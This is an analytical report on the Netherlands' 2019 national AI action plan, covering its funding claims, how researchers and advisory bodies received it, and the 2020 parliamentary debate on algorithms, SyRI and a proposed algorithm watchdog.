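# How parliament and experts received the Netherlands' 2019 AI action plan

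## What the 2019 plan promised

The Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence (SAPAI in its Dutch abbreviation) was the Netherlands' first national AI strategy. Mona Keijzer sent it to the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the directly elected chamber of the Dutch parliament, on 8 October 2019. Keijzer, a Christian Democrat, was State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, a junior minister's post, in Prime Minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet. The plan set out how the cabinet wanted to speed up the development and use of AI while protecting citizens' rights. The Dutch AI Coalition, a public-private partnership, started on the same day, and two other ministers sent parliament letters on human rights and on the government's own use of algorithms.

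### The run-up

The Netherlands was late to produce a national AI strategy. AINED's *AI voor Nederland* (2018) listed national AI strategies, and the last line of the list read "2019", "Nederland" and a question mark. AINED was a consortium of the employers' federation VNO-NCW, the research council NWO, the applied research organisation TNO, the AI research centre ICAI and an ICT advisory team, with support from the Boston Consulting Group and the think tank DenkWerk. It published the report on 6 November 2018, according to ict-research.nl's *Roadmap to a national AI strategy published*.

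AINED's main argument for acting quickly was that an early lead in AI lasts. In ordinary manufacturing, a latecomer can buy the same machines and hire a rival's staff, but a company that trains an AI system can keep both the data and the trained algorithm to itself. The best algorithm then attracts more users, who produce more data. AINED's examples were Facebook, Google, Alibaba and Tencent. These are consumer platforms whose users supply data for free, so the argument applies less obviously to a hospital or a machine builder.

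The consortium proposed seven goals, most with numerical targets to reach within five years. The targets included at least twice as many AI study places, twice as much reuse of public data, and a national research centre with more than 300 researchers. The consortium called the attitude of Dutch administrators wait-and-see and reactive. It wanted government to run ten AI applications at scale, with public approval helping to decide where. In a 2018 Boston Consulting Group survey that AINED cited, supporters of government AI outnumbered opponents by 40 percentage points for traffic and 18 for fraud detection, but opponents outnumbered supporters by 26 points for the courts.

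The European Commission also pushed for national AI strategies, asking member states to include investment sums and implementing measures, according to a paper in the records of the Tweede Kamer. Verhoeven (2018), in *Motie van het lid Verhoeven*, pointed to heavy investment by Germany and France and asked the government for a multi-year AI programme funded from the extra innovation budget. The Tweede Kamer rejected the motion a week after AINED's report came out. Its *Stemming motie Digitalisering* (2018) lists Keijzer's own party among those voting against.

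Keijzer first promised to deliver the plan before the summer of 2019, the trade magazine Computable reported, but the cabinet later postponed it until after the summer. Meanwhile, a public-private AI Task Force, whose members included VNO-NCW, Philips, IBM and Keijzer's ministry, worked with the departments on the text. Private parties and knowledge institutions contributed a position paper, Taskforce AI's *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen*. The plan describes that paper and the AINED report as important building blocks. Many of the employers and research organisations that judged the plan in October had therefore helped to write it.

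### Three tracks

The Dutch government's *Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie* has eleven objectives in three tracks.

Track 1 is about using the opportunities of AI. It is based on the view that companies will decide whether the country leads or follows, while the government creates the conditions and applies AI in its own work. The cabinet promised research agendas for 2020–2023 in areas such as health, farming and security, and opened an online AI course to every civil servant. The Interior Ministry would also run a second tender for AI solutions to public-sector problems.

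Track 2, creating the right conditions, covered research, education, data and computing power. The Education Ministry put an extra €70 million into university plans covering science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities, so AI was one of many beneficiaries. Digital literacy would enter the school curriculum, with a legal basis planned for 2021. Keijzer's ministry and the Dutch AI Coalition would hold sector-by-sector talks on what kept companies from sharing data.

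Track 3, "strengthening the foundations", covers rights, trust, fair markets and national security. The cabinet asked the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an official advisory body, to study AI's effect on public values. It also announced a "transparency lab" for government organisations and an inquiry into whether the existing supervisors were equipped to check algorithms.

Much of this was less substantial than the word "action" suggests. Of the seven actions listed under the objective of protecting public values and human rights, five are studies or explorations, one is a letter that a minister had already sent in June, and one is the transparency lab. None of the eleven objectives contains a number. AINED had wanted the reuse of public data to double, but the plan's objective is that the Netherlands "has more usable data".

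The Dutch government's *Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence*, the official English version, describes the plan as an agenda with annual updates. The cabinet would report to the House through the progress report on its general digitalisation strategy, and each ministry would evaluate its own actions by its own method. The governance section does not provide for an evaluation of the plan as a whole, which makes it hard to judge later whether the plan succeeded.

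### The Dutch AI Coalition

The cabinet left much of Track 1 to the Dutch AI Coalition (Nederlandse AI Coalitie), which began with 65 participants, including Keijzer's ministry. The coalition's founding agenda is more specific than the plan. Within three years, the coalition wanted ten AI applications built and tested, 400 extra researchers on AI programmes at Dutch institutions, a European knowledge and innovation centre in the Netherlands, and practical ethical guidelines with broad support. Working groups would deal with talent, research, data sharing, public acceptance and start-ups.

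The Coalition had a small central office with a budget of about €1.2 million a year, half from the ministry and half from members. Companies with a turnover above €25 million paid €15,000 a year and most other organisations paid €1,000. The agenda lists lobbying for additional AI funding in the Netherlands among the Coalition's supporting activities, so the ministry was paying half the running costs of a body that would ask the government for more money. A senior ministry official also co-signed the agenda's foreword. Dutch innovation policy often works through partnerships like this, but the Coalition's financial aims were not cabinet policy.

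### The money

On the day of the launch, the ministry put the cabinet's AI spending for 2019 at €64 million, according to Computable. It gave no breakdown, and the figure does not appear in the plan's financial appendix.

Basic national funding for AI research and innovation is about €45 million a year, according to an estimate in the appendix. Of this, €15 million helps companies take part in European technology programmes. Another €11 million from the Ministry of Economic Affairs goes to TNO, a subsidy for public-private research and regional development companies. The Defence Ministry spends €10 million on security research at TNO, other ministries together spend €5 million, and €4 million goes to public-private research through the Education Ministry and NWO. The appendix also lists €18 million for a new supercomputer and a recent €19 million grant to six universities for research on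 how AI can strengthen human intelligence. Adding the grant to the €45 million gives €64 million, which may be how the ministry reached that figure, but the calculation appears in neither the appendix nor Computable's report.

The €19 million grant also shows how the government counted AI spending. Most Dutch innovation money is generic funding, meaning subsidies and tax credits open to every technology, and officials work out afterwards how much went to AI. For the main research tax credit, they searched project descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "autonomous" and found 7,491 matching projects in 2018 (5.8% of the total), up from 2,789 (1.8%) in 2014. According to a footnote, nobody validated these results, and a company using such a term may not be developing AI. Part of the growth could therefore come from the terms becoming more fashionable.

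| Amount | Purpose | Status in October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| €64 million in 2019 | Government spending on AI | Existing spending, no breakdown |
| About €45 million a year | Basic funding for AI research and innovation | Existing spending, estimate |
| €18 million | Supercomputer for research | Committed, not for AI alone |
| €10 million a year | Innovation programmes for key technologies | Committed in spring 2019, AI's share open |
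| Another €64 million a year | Doubling of the public contribution | Ambition |
| €2 billion over seven years | Public and private investment together | Aim of the Dutch AI Coalition |

The €10 million a year was the clearest new and lasting funding in the appendix, but AI had to share it with the other "key technologies", a policy category that includes quantum technology and photonics. For anything larger, the cabinet referred to a possible investment fund, which two ministers were studying and would report on in early 2020. This became the National Growth Fund, which later paid for the AiNed programme.

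Doubling was an "ambition" with no budget line. Keijzer spoke of raising joint investment by companies, knowledge institutions and government in the short term, without naming a year. The €2 billion was even less firm. Hueck and van Wijnen (2019), in *Bedrijfsleven wil miljard in AI steken*, reported the day before the launch that business hoped to put in a little over €1 billion over seven years, about €150 million a year, and that the actual sum would depend on which projects came along. The state had to provide the other half. Verhoeven and Amhaouch (2019), in *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Amhaouch*, described €1 billion of public money over seven years as the Coalition's wish.

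The doubling and the €2 billion seem to have been largely the same goal. Twice €64 million is €128 million a year, or €896 million over seven years. Adding the companies' €150 million a year brings the total to about €1.95 billion. If so, almost half of the public share was money the government was already spending, and the new public money that everyone hoped for was about €450 million.

Press reports blurred the difference between hope and commitment. Computable reported in its opening sentence that the cabinet and companies were investing about €2 billion together, and only later described the sum as something the Coalition was striving for. *Security Management* wrote more carefully that the government "wants" to double its contribution, but announced extra money in its headline, *Extra geld voor ontwikkeling kunstmatige intelligentie*. Some extra money followed in 2020, when the cabinet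 gave the Coalition €23.5 million for 2020–2024, as Computable reported. That is less than €5 million a year, while doubling the contribution required €64 million a year.

### The two letters of the same day

Keijzer's cover letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2019), explains how the cabinet divided the subject. The plan set out the overall approach and dealt only briefly with public values. The cabinet treated the effects on human rights in a separate letter because they were complex and potentially significant. It did the same for safeguards on data analysis by government.

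Kajsa Ollongren, the Minister of the Interior, signed the letter on AI, public values and human rights, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019). It covers six values and the main risks to each, such as biased data that lead to discrimination, or opaque algorithms that make it harder for people to defend their rights in court. Ollongren promised a platform for public bodies to share knowledge and align policy. She also promised to translate abstract values into design principles for developers, beginning with non-discrimination. She thought it was too early to judge whether standards and audits worked, let alone to make them compulsory.

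The letter on safeguards, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2019), came from Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection. Dekker wrote that existing rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, were not specific enough to contain the risks of algorithmic data analysis. The plan's summary was more reassuring and described the necessary legislation as in force or in the making. The two statements are compatible, but the plan alone would not have shown readers that the responsible minister saw a gap in the law.

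Dekker proposed guidelines first and legislation later. The Dutch government's *Richtlijnen voor het toepassen van algoritmes door overheden*, attached to the letter, cover topics such as explaining an algorithm's results, auditing it and informing the public. They were not binding, and the cabinet would evaluate them shortly after the summer of 2020. The law would apply to public bodies when they profile individuals, or when they analyse a street or neighbourhood in ways that use personal data and carry similar risks. Dekker also proposed that public bodies should not use algorithms too complex to reasonably explain. He left companies out because he thought European rules would suit them better.

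The letter also made Dekker generally responsible for rules on transparency and legal protection around algorithms, the State Secretary for the Interior responsible for public administration, and Keijzer responsible for business and consumers. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020) records that members of parliament asked Dekker which far-reaching data analyses the government was running.

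Many critics who found the plan's ethics thin were talking about matters the cabinet had covered in the letters, and the cabinet later told the Tweede Kamer that the three documents together set out its AI policy. That answers the charge that it had ignored the government's own algorithms, but not the complaint that all three documents gave public bodies only voluntary guidelines and a promise of legislation.

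### Evidence on the plan's reception

Comments from researchers, employers and civil society show what each group wanted from the plan, though many of them stood to receive the money they were asking for. Spending can be compared across countries only where governments count it in the same way, and generic funding makes that difficult for the Netherlands. The parliamentary record, including a committee debate in March 2020, shows who asked for what and what Keijzer promised in return, but it is weak evidence of whether anything changed outside parliament. Evaluations are better evidence of that, although the plan set few measurable targets to assess it against. Later policy documents show which parts successor cabinets kept, but a cabinet can drop a policy for reasons that have little to do with how well it worked.

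## Reactions of researchers, employers and civil society, and the spending figures

### Calls for money before publication

Some of the criticism came before the plan was published on 8 October 2019, as calls for government funding. Max Welling, a professor of machine learning at the University of Amsterdam who also held a senior post at the chip company Qualcomm, had recently lost a young researcher to a German university. Welling told Hueck and van Wijnen the day before the launch that the university had offered a much better salary and more room for the researcher's own work, and that competing with that would cost money. Maarten de Rijke, director of the AI research centre ICAI, warned in the same article that talent, start-ups and investors would go elsewhere if the government did not pay. Insiders already expected the cabinet to promise no concrete sums.

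De Rijke also wanted more central direction, and said that the French state had obliged sixteen Paris hospitals to share patient data in a single system. Strict privacy rules made Dutch hospitals wary of sharing theirs, and a bigger research budget would not have solved that problem.

The employers expected the government to match their €150 million a year, but said they would go ahead without a subsidy. That makes it harder to argue that the companies' money depended on the state's. Universities, hospitals and other institutions in Amsterdam hoped to invest €1 billion in buildings and people over ten years. That averages €100 million a year, more than the €64 million the ministry counted for the whole government.

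StartupDelta, the interest group for Dutch start-ups, used figures on private investment to argue for a national AI strategy. According to those figures, reported by the technology news site Techzine, investors had put €102 million into Dutch AI start-ups in one year, against €348 million in France, €243 million in Germany and €1.2 billion in the United Kingdom. StartupDelta considered the Dutch sum far too low in relative terms. Per inhabitant, however, it was about €5.90, more than in France (€5.20) and Germany (€2.90) but less than in the United Kingdom (€18).

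### Verdicts on the published plan

After the launch, Research Professional News reported that Dutch industry was prepared to invest heavily, but that it was unclear how much support the government would give.

Two days after the launch, five large companies made a more definite offer than the cabinet had. Ahold Delhaize, Philips, KLM, ING and the railway company NS would help pay the salaries of at least 25 new academics for five to ten years, according to DutchNews' *Five Dutch companies club together to fund university AI researchers* (2019). The scheme, called Kickstart AI, would cost tens of millions of euros. In a press statement about it, De Rijke warned that the shortage of talent would remain a major obstacle "without a national AI strategy", although the cabinet had just launched its plan. De Rijke may have written the statement before the launch, or may not have considered the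 plan a national strategy.

The Advisory Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (AWTI), an independent body that advises the government and parliament, was more critical in January 2020. Its *A more forceful choice for key technologies* (2020) discusses the plan together with the government's general digitalisation strategy. The council wrote that such plans list ambitions and themes but mainly "sweep together existing measures, initiatives and budgets" that ministries had set up separately. It found too few concrete measures in them, and no link between developing technology and protecting public values. The council's view carries more weight than those of the plan's would-be beneficiaries because its members, who came from research and industry, did not sit as representatives of any interest, and the council was not asking for money for itself. Its criticism also fits the plan's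 financial appendix, which consists largely of existing spending.

ALLAI, an organisation that campaigns for responsible AI, reached a similar conclusion from an ethical and legal perspective. Its position paper, *Artificiele Intelligentie*, is undated but must be from after 19 February 2020, because it lists a European Commission white paper of that date. ALLAI called the policy fragmented across ministries and the cabinet too "nonchalant" about both opportunities and risks. It argued that the cabinet gave the opportunities too little money and named the risks without really addressing them.

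ALLAI's example was SyRI (System Risk Indication), a government system that linked personal data to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. The District Court of The Hague had just ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI was older than the plan, so the ruling is little evidence of the plan's effects, but it supports ALLAI's point that the state was already using risky systems while the cabinet was still announcing studies. Dekker had conceded part of this in October, writing that existing rules were not specific enough.

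ALLAI proposed a "stress test" of existing law to find out whether AI undermines the aims of each law and whether supervisors can still enforce it. It advised the Netherlands to join a European test, if there was one, to avoid duplicating the work. On this point ALLAI was close to the cabinet, which also preferred European rules for companies.

*Lack of funding leaves Dutch AI lagging* gives no date for Vermeer's interviews with Welling, De Rijke and Frank van Harmelen, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, so the interviews cannot count as verdicts on the plan. Van Harmelen told Vermeer that most AI publications still came from Europe. But the Rathenau Instituut, which studies the role of science and technology in society, reports in *Research on artificial intelligence in the Netherlands* that 26% of AI publications from 2013–2018 had a Chinese author and 22% had an author from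 the EU, excluding the United Kingdom.

The same figures only partly support the claim that Dutch AI was lagging. Dutch researchers contributed to 1.3% of the world's AI publications, compared with 2.1% of publications in all fields. But Dutch AI papers received more than twice as many citations as the world average, and AI's share of Dutch publications rose by 115% between 2013 and 2018, before the plan existed.

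### Enrolment caps on AI degrees

The day after the launch, the newspaper NRC reported that several universities limited the number of students in their AI degrees. A parliamentary committee asked Education Minister Ingrid van Engelshoven to respond, and she replied by letter on 15 November (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2019).

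Van Engelshoven confirmed that four of the five bachelor's programmes in AI had a cap. Nijmegen, Groningen and Utrecht each admitted 150 first-year students and the University of Amsterdam admitted 200, or 650 in total. The Vrije Universiteit had no limit. Delft and Eindhoven also capped their computer science degrees, at 500 and 275 places. The universities could not find or pay enough lecturers to keep up with demand.

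Her main answer was a research plan for science and engineering that would create 340 permanent academic posts, 63 of them in computer science. More researchers would also mean more teaching. The cabinet was also shifting education funding towards universities with many science and engineering students, and universities would have to apply for permission to set a cap. Utrecht had announced more places in AI, and Eindhoven more in computer science.

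AINED had asked for at least twice as many AI study places within five years. Van Engelshoven expected student numbers to keep rising, but gave no target and no date for ending the caps. Money alone could not have ended the caps quickly, because Dutch universities were competing with companies and foreign universities for lecturers. Kickstart AI's 25 posts were a substantial addition to the 63 in the minister's plan. By putting academics partly on company payrolls, the five firms could also offer higher salaries, which addressed the salary problem Welling had described.

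### Comparison with France and Germany

Critics who call the Dutch funding modest usually compare it with two foreign announcements. Hueck and van Wijnen reported that President Emmanuel Macron had promised €1.5 billion for AI up to 2022, and the German government €3 billion up to 2025. Macron announced his plan in the spring of 2018, so the French money covers at most five budget years, or €300 million a year. The German announcement came in November 2018 and covers about seven years, or €429 million a year. The last column of the table shows the yearly sums per inhabitant, based on populations of 67 million for France, 83 million for Germany and 17.3 million for the Netherlands.

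| Public money for AI | Total | Per year | Per inhabitant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, announced | €1.5 billion over five years | €300 million | €4.50 |
| Germany, announced | €3 billion over seven years | €429 million | €5.20 |
| Netherlands, basic funding | €315 million over seven years | €45 million | €2.60 |
| Netherlands, ministry's figure for 2019 | €448 million over seven years | €64 million | €3.70 |
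| Netherlands, if doubled | €896 million over seven years | €128 million | €7.40 |

Germany's yearly sum is almost seven times the Dutch €64 million, but only 1.4 times as much per inhabitant. If the Dutch contribution had been doubled, spending per inhabitant would have been well above that of Germany and France, even with the French money spread over four years, which gives €5.60 per inhabitant.

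The comparison is less favourable to the Netherlands than it looks, because the French and German governments announced their sums as money for AI, while the Dutch €64 million a year was existing spending. The Dutch figure also probably includes the whole €19 million grant for AI research. The same grant scheme paid €18.8 million for quantum software over ten years, according to a letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer. If the AI grant runs for as long, the yearly Dutch figure falls to about €47 million, or €2.70 per inhabitant.

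Counting only new money makes the gap much wider. Even if all of the plan's €10 million a year for key technologies had gone to AI, that would have been less than €0.60 per inhabitant.

Other evidence suggests that the Dutch figures are too low. The Rathenau Instituut found that the research council NWO gave AI projects €101.8 million in 2016–2019, about €25 million a year. The plan's estimate of basic funding includes only €4 million a year for public-private research through NWO and the Education Ministry, so it seems to leave out most ordinary academic grants.

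It also leaves out the main research tax credit, which had a budget of €1.37 billion in 2018, according to the Dutch government's *Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie 2020* (2020). If the 5.8% of projects that officials linked to AI were of average size, they received about €79 million, more than the €64 million total. But the officials' keyword search was unreliable, and a fair comparison with France would also have to include French tax credits. AWTI noted that France spends an even larger share of its economy on these credits than the Netherlands.

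The criticism that funding was modest is therefore correct for the new money that the cabinet had chosen to spend on AI. The figures for total public spending on AI are too uncertain to show that the Netherlands spent less per inhabitant than other countries.

### Earmarked money for key technologies

Scholten, Oomens and colleagues (2019) did try to count public investment in key technologies in the same way across ten countries in *Publieke investeringen in sleuteltechnologieën*, a study by the consultancy Technopolis. Keijzer commissioned the study and sent it to the Tweede Kamer in June 2019, four months before the plan. It covers only money that governments had earmarked in advance.

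AWTI based its financial advice on the results. The Netherlands spent €144 million a year specifically on key technologies, while most of the other countries spent at least 0.1% of their gross domestic product. For the Netherlands, 0.1% would have been at least €800 million, so the shortfall was about €650 million a year. Flanders spent more than the Netherlands despite its much smaller population. AWTI recommended an extra €500 million to €1 billion a year for all key technologies together, and did not want the money taken from general research.

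This method makes any country that relies on generic funding appear to spend little. AWTI named the Netherlands, France and Belgium as countries of that type, so France, despite Macron's big announcement, funded innovation in much the same way as the Netherlands. The €144 million leaves out most of what the Dutch state spent on innovation. The Dutch government reported that the economic ministry's generic instruments alone came to almost €1.6 billion in 2020.

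AWTI replied that generic funding is a poor substitute even when there is plenty of it, because companies and research institutes decide where it goes, which spreads it thinly and leaves the government only able to react to their choices. The council wanted researchers, companies and civil society organisations to propose national programmes, and independent experts to choose among them. It thought choosing between AI and photonics made no sense, because the Netherlands was strong in both, and that the choice should be between specific technologies and applications within such fields. Under this system the Dutch AI Coalition would have had to compete for its money, and AWTI hoped this would reduce the influence of "powerful lobbyists".

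When Economic Affairs Minister Micky Adriaansens sent parliament a National Technology Strategy in the 2023–2024 session, the minister still cited the advice to argue that sufficient money was needed.

### New money since 2019

In 2020 Keijzer made two separate awards of €23.5 million, one for quantum technology and one for AI. On 17 February she told the Tweede Kamer that quantum technology would receive the money over five years. The digitalisation strategy, which she sent to the Tweede Kamer on 25 June, gave the same amount to the Dutch AI Coalition for 2020–2024. The strategy's financial annex lists the two awards separately.

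Both awards came from money that the cabinet had set aside for key technologies in spring 2019. This appears to be the €10 million a year in the plan's appendix, or €50 million over five years, of which the two awards used €47 million. The cabinet seems only to have divided a sum it had already announced, although Computable described the AI Coalition's money as extra. Each field got €4.7 million a year, while the quantum researchers' agenda had asked for €34.5 million a year.

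Press reports again made the sums look bigger. The ministry's figure for all government spending on AI was €64 million, but NL Times' *Artificial intelligence the focus of Cabinet's new digital strategy* reported that the Coalition alone had received that amount in 2019 and that the cabinet would double it in 2020.

The Dutch government also counted €35 million for large research facilities as additional spending relevant to AI, although that money also paid for data sharing and computing power in radio astronomy, the social sciences and DNA research. A new applied AI programme at the research organisation TNO was a better example of targeted spending. It received €9 million a year, of which €6 million was additional cabinet money. In the autumn, Computable found that the ministries' budgets for 2021 were full of remarks about the importance of AI but contained little that was concrete.

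The larger sums came from the National Growth Fund. The cabinet set it up in 2020 with €20 billion for projects that promote long-term economic growth, according to Holland High Tech's *KIA Sleuteltechnologieën* (2023). Government and industry drew up the AiNed programme, which was meant to generate €2.1 billion of investment in AI over 2021–2027. In April 2021 the fund awarded €276 million for the first phase, as the Rathenau Instituut reported. This was 13% of the planned investment, or about a quarter of the public share if the state was to supply half, as in the Coalition's 2019 plans.

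The award looks better when measured against the cabinet's own ambition. AiNed's first phase and the Coalition's €23.5 million add up to almost €300 million, two thirds of the new public money needed to double the €64 million a year over seven years. Spread over 2021–2027, the AiNed award comes to €39 million a year. Together with the basic €45 million a year, it brings Dutch funding to about €4.90 per inhabitant, between the French and German figures of 2018. These are awards, however, and payments can be later or lower.

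Generic funding has become less generous to some AI researchers. Until 2024, a public allowance, the PPS-toeslag, topped up companies' investments in joint research. In *Einde aan een Nederlandse traditie in onderzoek en innovatie?*, an appeal to Prime Minister Dick Schoof's cabinet, ICAI's two directors, Smit and De Rijke, objected to its abolition. They argued that government now steered research money towards its own agendas and that joint projects started by companies were declining fast. They gave no figures for the decline, and ICAI had a direct interest, with almost 350 doctoral researchers in such partnerships. AWTI made nearly the opposite complaint, that companies and institutes had too much say over where public money went.

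## The parliamentary record

On 12 March 2020, five months after the plan was published, seven members of parliament questioned Keijzer about it for three hours in a committee debate. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020) records the exchange word for word. It is good evidence of what each party wanted and what Keijzer promised, but it cannot show whether the promises had any effect. Some of its figures are rough because Keijzer worked them out during the debate.

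Besides the plan, the agenda included the Technopolis study of spending on key technologies, a European paper on trust in AI and the cabinet's response to the quantum researchers. It did not include Ollongren's letter on human rights or Dekker's on government data analysis. The Tweede Kamer's committee on the digital future later noted that the three letters of October 2019 had gone to three different committees. Members who wanted to discuss the government's own algorithms on 12 March therefore had to question the state secretary for business.

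### Money for key technologies

Kees Verhoeven, of the liberal party D66, said the plan fell short on investment. He spoke of €1 billion over seven years as money the state was making available, although it was only what the Dutch AI Coalition hoped for. He objected that too much of it would come from generic funding and from uncertain sources such as the growth fund, which he said was far from ready.

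Dennis Wiersma, of Rutte's party, the VVD, said it was "completely vague" how much public money went to each key technology. Wiersma compared the plan's €45 million a year with the Coalition's €1 billion, which would require about €145 million a year from the state, and suggested finding the difference in existing budgets. One proposal was to use a planned increase of about €20 million in the National Science Agenda, a public research programme. Another was to reserve part of the €100 million that NWO spent on joint projects with companies, and to raise the public allowance for such projects from 30% to 50% when they involved key technologies.

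Mustafa Amhaouch of the Christian Democrats (CDA) thought existing budgets could pay for a small step at most. He looked to the growth fund and to Invest-NL, a state investment company, and said money should not be the problem once there were good plans. Wiersma objected that this meant waiting a year or two, and the chair suggested that the governing parties have a coffee. AiNed did wait thirteen months for its first award from the fund, but the award was far larger than anything Wiersma's proposals would have raised.

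All three men belonged to governing parties and wanted more money for AI. In November 2018, however, the VVD and the CDA had voted against Verhoeven's call for a funded AI programme, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the vote.

Kathalijne Buitenweg, of the opposition party GreenLeft, cared more about who decided where the money went. She quoted an article by Maarten Camps, the top civil servant at Keijzer's ministry. Camps had written that generic funding is cheap to run and keeps the state from backing the wrong companies, but that it mostly produces small improvements and can neglect innovations that society needs. Buitenweg wanted the state to set a direction. She called the tax discount on profits from innovation a present to companies, given without requiring them to show any benefit to society in return. Keijzer replied that there was nothing wrong with making money. She agreed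 with Camps that the state should also invest in a more targeted way, as long as it left generic funding alone.

Before the debate, FME, the technology industry's employers' organisation, told the committee in its letter *AO Kunstmatige Intelligentie & Sleuteltechnologieën* (2020) that the Netherlands was well placed to profit from AI, quantum technology and photonics. Verhoeven came to the debate from a visit to FME and apologised for missing a briefing by AWTI. When Selçuk Öztürk, of the party DENK, warned that powerful lobbies were leaving parliament with less and less say, Verhoeven answered that members were responsible for weighing what lobbyists told them. Keijzer said she cherished the business lobby on this subject because the companies put in hundreds of millions of euros themselves.

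Asked about funding, Keijzer mainly cited €981 million a year for key technologies, from an agreement between government, companies and research institutes. Part of that total was an assumption about money the partners had not yet divided. She added €165 million from the main research tax credit, based on an estimate that 15% of the credit went to key technologies, for a total of more than €1.1 billion.

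Wiersma asked how much of this was public. Keijzer said that €567 million of the €981 million was private, which left €424 million in public money, including European and regional subsidies. The correct difference is €414 million. She compared her figure with the agreement's total of €4.9 billion and accepted that it was about 10%, then pointed out that the €4.9 billion also included private money. The corrected figure is about 15% of the €2.85 billion that Wiersma gave for public innovation spending.

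Wiersma had asked for the amount per technology, but Keijzer never gave one for AI. She said only that everything she had told members about key technologies also applied to AI. She had no money for a higher allowance, and reserving NWO's budget would take funds from other subjects. She found the science agenda idea sensible but needed the education minister's agreement.

Keijzer also compared the Dutch method with the French one. She said President Macron stands in front of Versailles and "slings 2 or 3 billion into the world", while the Dutch make policy together with universities, companies and provinces. She was answering a question about quantum research, not defending the AI budget, but the remark suggests that she thought little of judging policy by large announcements.

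### Researchers leaving the country

Members from the VVD, the CDA and GreenLeft worried about researchers moving abroad. Wiersma said German universities were hiring people from Twente and Amsterdam by offering them five or six doctoral students each. Keijzer did not know whether anyone had studied why researchers left, and promised to find out.

Keijzer answered on 2 July 2020, in a letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer. It relied mainly on the Rathenau Instituut, which had tracked AI scientists connected to Dutch institutions from 2009 to 2018. Of these, 14% had left for more than two years and 13% had arrived for more than two years. Another 35% had spent only a short time in the Netherlands. She concluded that the country had a "brain exchange" and not a brain drain.

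The numbers support her on quantity but are less reassuring on quality. Work by the scientists who left had a citation score of 2.49, 17% higher than the 2.12 of those who arrived, a difference the letter described as not large. The letter also gave little weight to salaries, based on interviews with scientists who had chosen to work in the Netherlands, a group that excluded people who had left for better pay. It acknowledged that there was no research on the current position of young researchers in computer science and AI, where staff were scarcest. Welling's complaint the previous autumn had been about one such researcher.

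### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

SyRI had been in the news for weeks when the committee met. Public bodies such as municipalities, the tax authority and the benefits agencies could ask the Ministry of Social Affairs to link their files on the residents of an area. SyRI compared the linked data with a risk model and listed people who might be committing fraud, whom officials could investigate. Residents did not know the system had examined them, and the state kept the risk model secret.

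On 5 February 2020, a court ruled against SyRI in a case brought by a group of civil society organisations. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether its intrusion on people's private lives was justified. They also saw a risk of discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem neighbourhoods. The state did not appeal.

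Verhoeven used SyRI to argue that principles such as fairness and explainability meant little until someone made them concrete. Until a few weeks earlier, he said, Rotterdam and other places had been allowed to use the system. Öztürk asked Keijzer to test every government algorithm against the criteria the court had applied. He also asked how many similar systems there were, and whether she could promise that the government would not use technology it could not explain or check. Keijzer answered none of the three questions, and did not mention that Dekker had proposed something close to that promise in October. When she reached her folder on ethics, supervision and discrimination, she said that her earlier replies had covered the subject well enough for the moment.

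Öztürk's question about the childcare benefits scandal also went unanswered. Tax officials had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back large sums. Öztürk asked whether the tax authority had used algorithms in these cases. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that the benefits office had used an algorithm that automatically flagged applications as risky, with nationality as one of the indicators. Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Keijzer was not responsible for the tax authority and may not have known the answer, but she did not offer to find out, although she had done so for Wiersma's question about researchers.

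### The call for an algorithm watchdog

The idea of a special supervisor for algorithms was older than the plan. In spring 2019 the broadcaster NOS reported that the government was using predictive algorithms on a large scale. Verhoeven complained that nobody kept a central record of them, Computable wrote. He and the Christian Democrat Harry van der Molen asked the cabinet for a guideline on algorithms with serious consequences for citizens' rights and for a proposal on supervising the government's use of them, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of 29 May. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Digitale Overheid* (2019) shows that the House adopted the motion in June, although two governing parties, the VVD and the Christian Union, voted against it. In a second motion that September, Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019) wanted public bodies to report intrusive algorithms because, they said,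 the government itself had no clear view of them.

In March 2020 the CDA, D66, the Labour Party (PvdA) and DENK all supported an algorithm watchdog, but they meant different things by it. Amhaouch wanted to find out whether one was feasible and thought that prevention began with diverse teams of programmers. Öztürk wanted a separate body to protect human rights that could examine government algorithms both before and after their introduction. Henk Moorlag of Labour saw a weakness in a supervisor that checks only afterwards. He said that even a telephone plug carries a safety mark, and suggested voluntary certification for algorithms, compulsory in some cases. Amhaouch was reluctant to keep adding new certificates.

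Keijzer opposed the watchdog. She argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, so a single supervisor would need expertise in every sector that used it and would grow into a "moloch". She said the Netherlands already had a data protection authority for privacy and an Institute for Human Rights for discrimination, and citizens could ask a court whether an official decision was properly reasoned. She added that anything forbidden in the analogue world was also forbidden in the digital world.

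Buitenweg, who had worked at the Institute for Human Rights, did not believe it examined algorithms. It acts on complaints, she said, and people often don't know that an algorithm has treated them unfairly, even when a bias affects a whole group. She wanted a body that could look "under the bonnet" without waiting for a complaint, in confidence if companies had secrets to protect. Keijzer called this an incredibly interesting discussion and moved on to facial recognition. She had arranged, or was about to arrange, a meeting with the institute's chair.

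Frissen, van Eck and Drouen (2019) had already studied the supervision of government algorithms in *Onderzoek Toezicht op het gebruik van algoritmen door de overheid*. They advised against a separate supervisor and a reporting duty for the time being, and recommended that public bodies assess an algorithm's impact instead, according to the letter that presented the study to parliament, *Aanbieding onderzoek* (2019). This advice supports Keijzer's conclusion. The same letter supports Buitenweg's suspicion, because interviews had turned up no systematic research yet into the government's use of algorithms. Nobody mentioned the study on 12 March. The Tweede Kamer's records list it on the agenda of a different committee debate in 2020.

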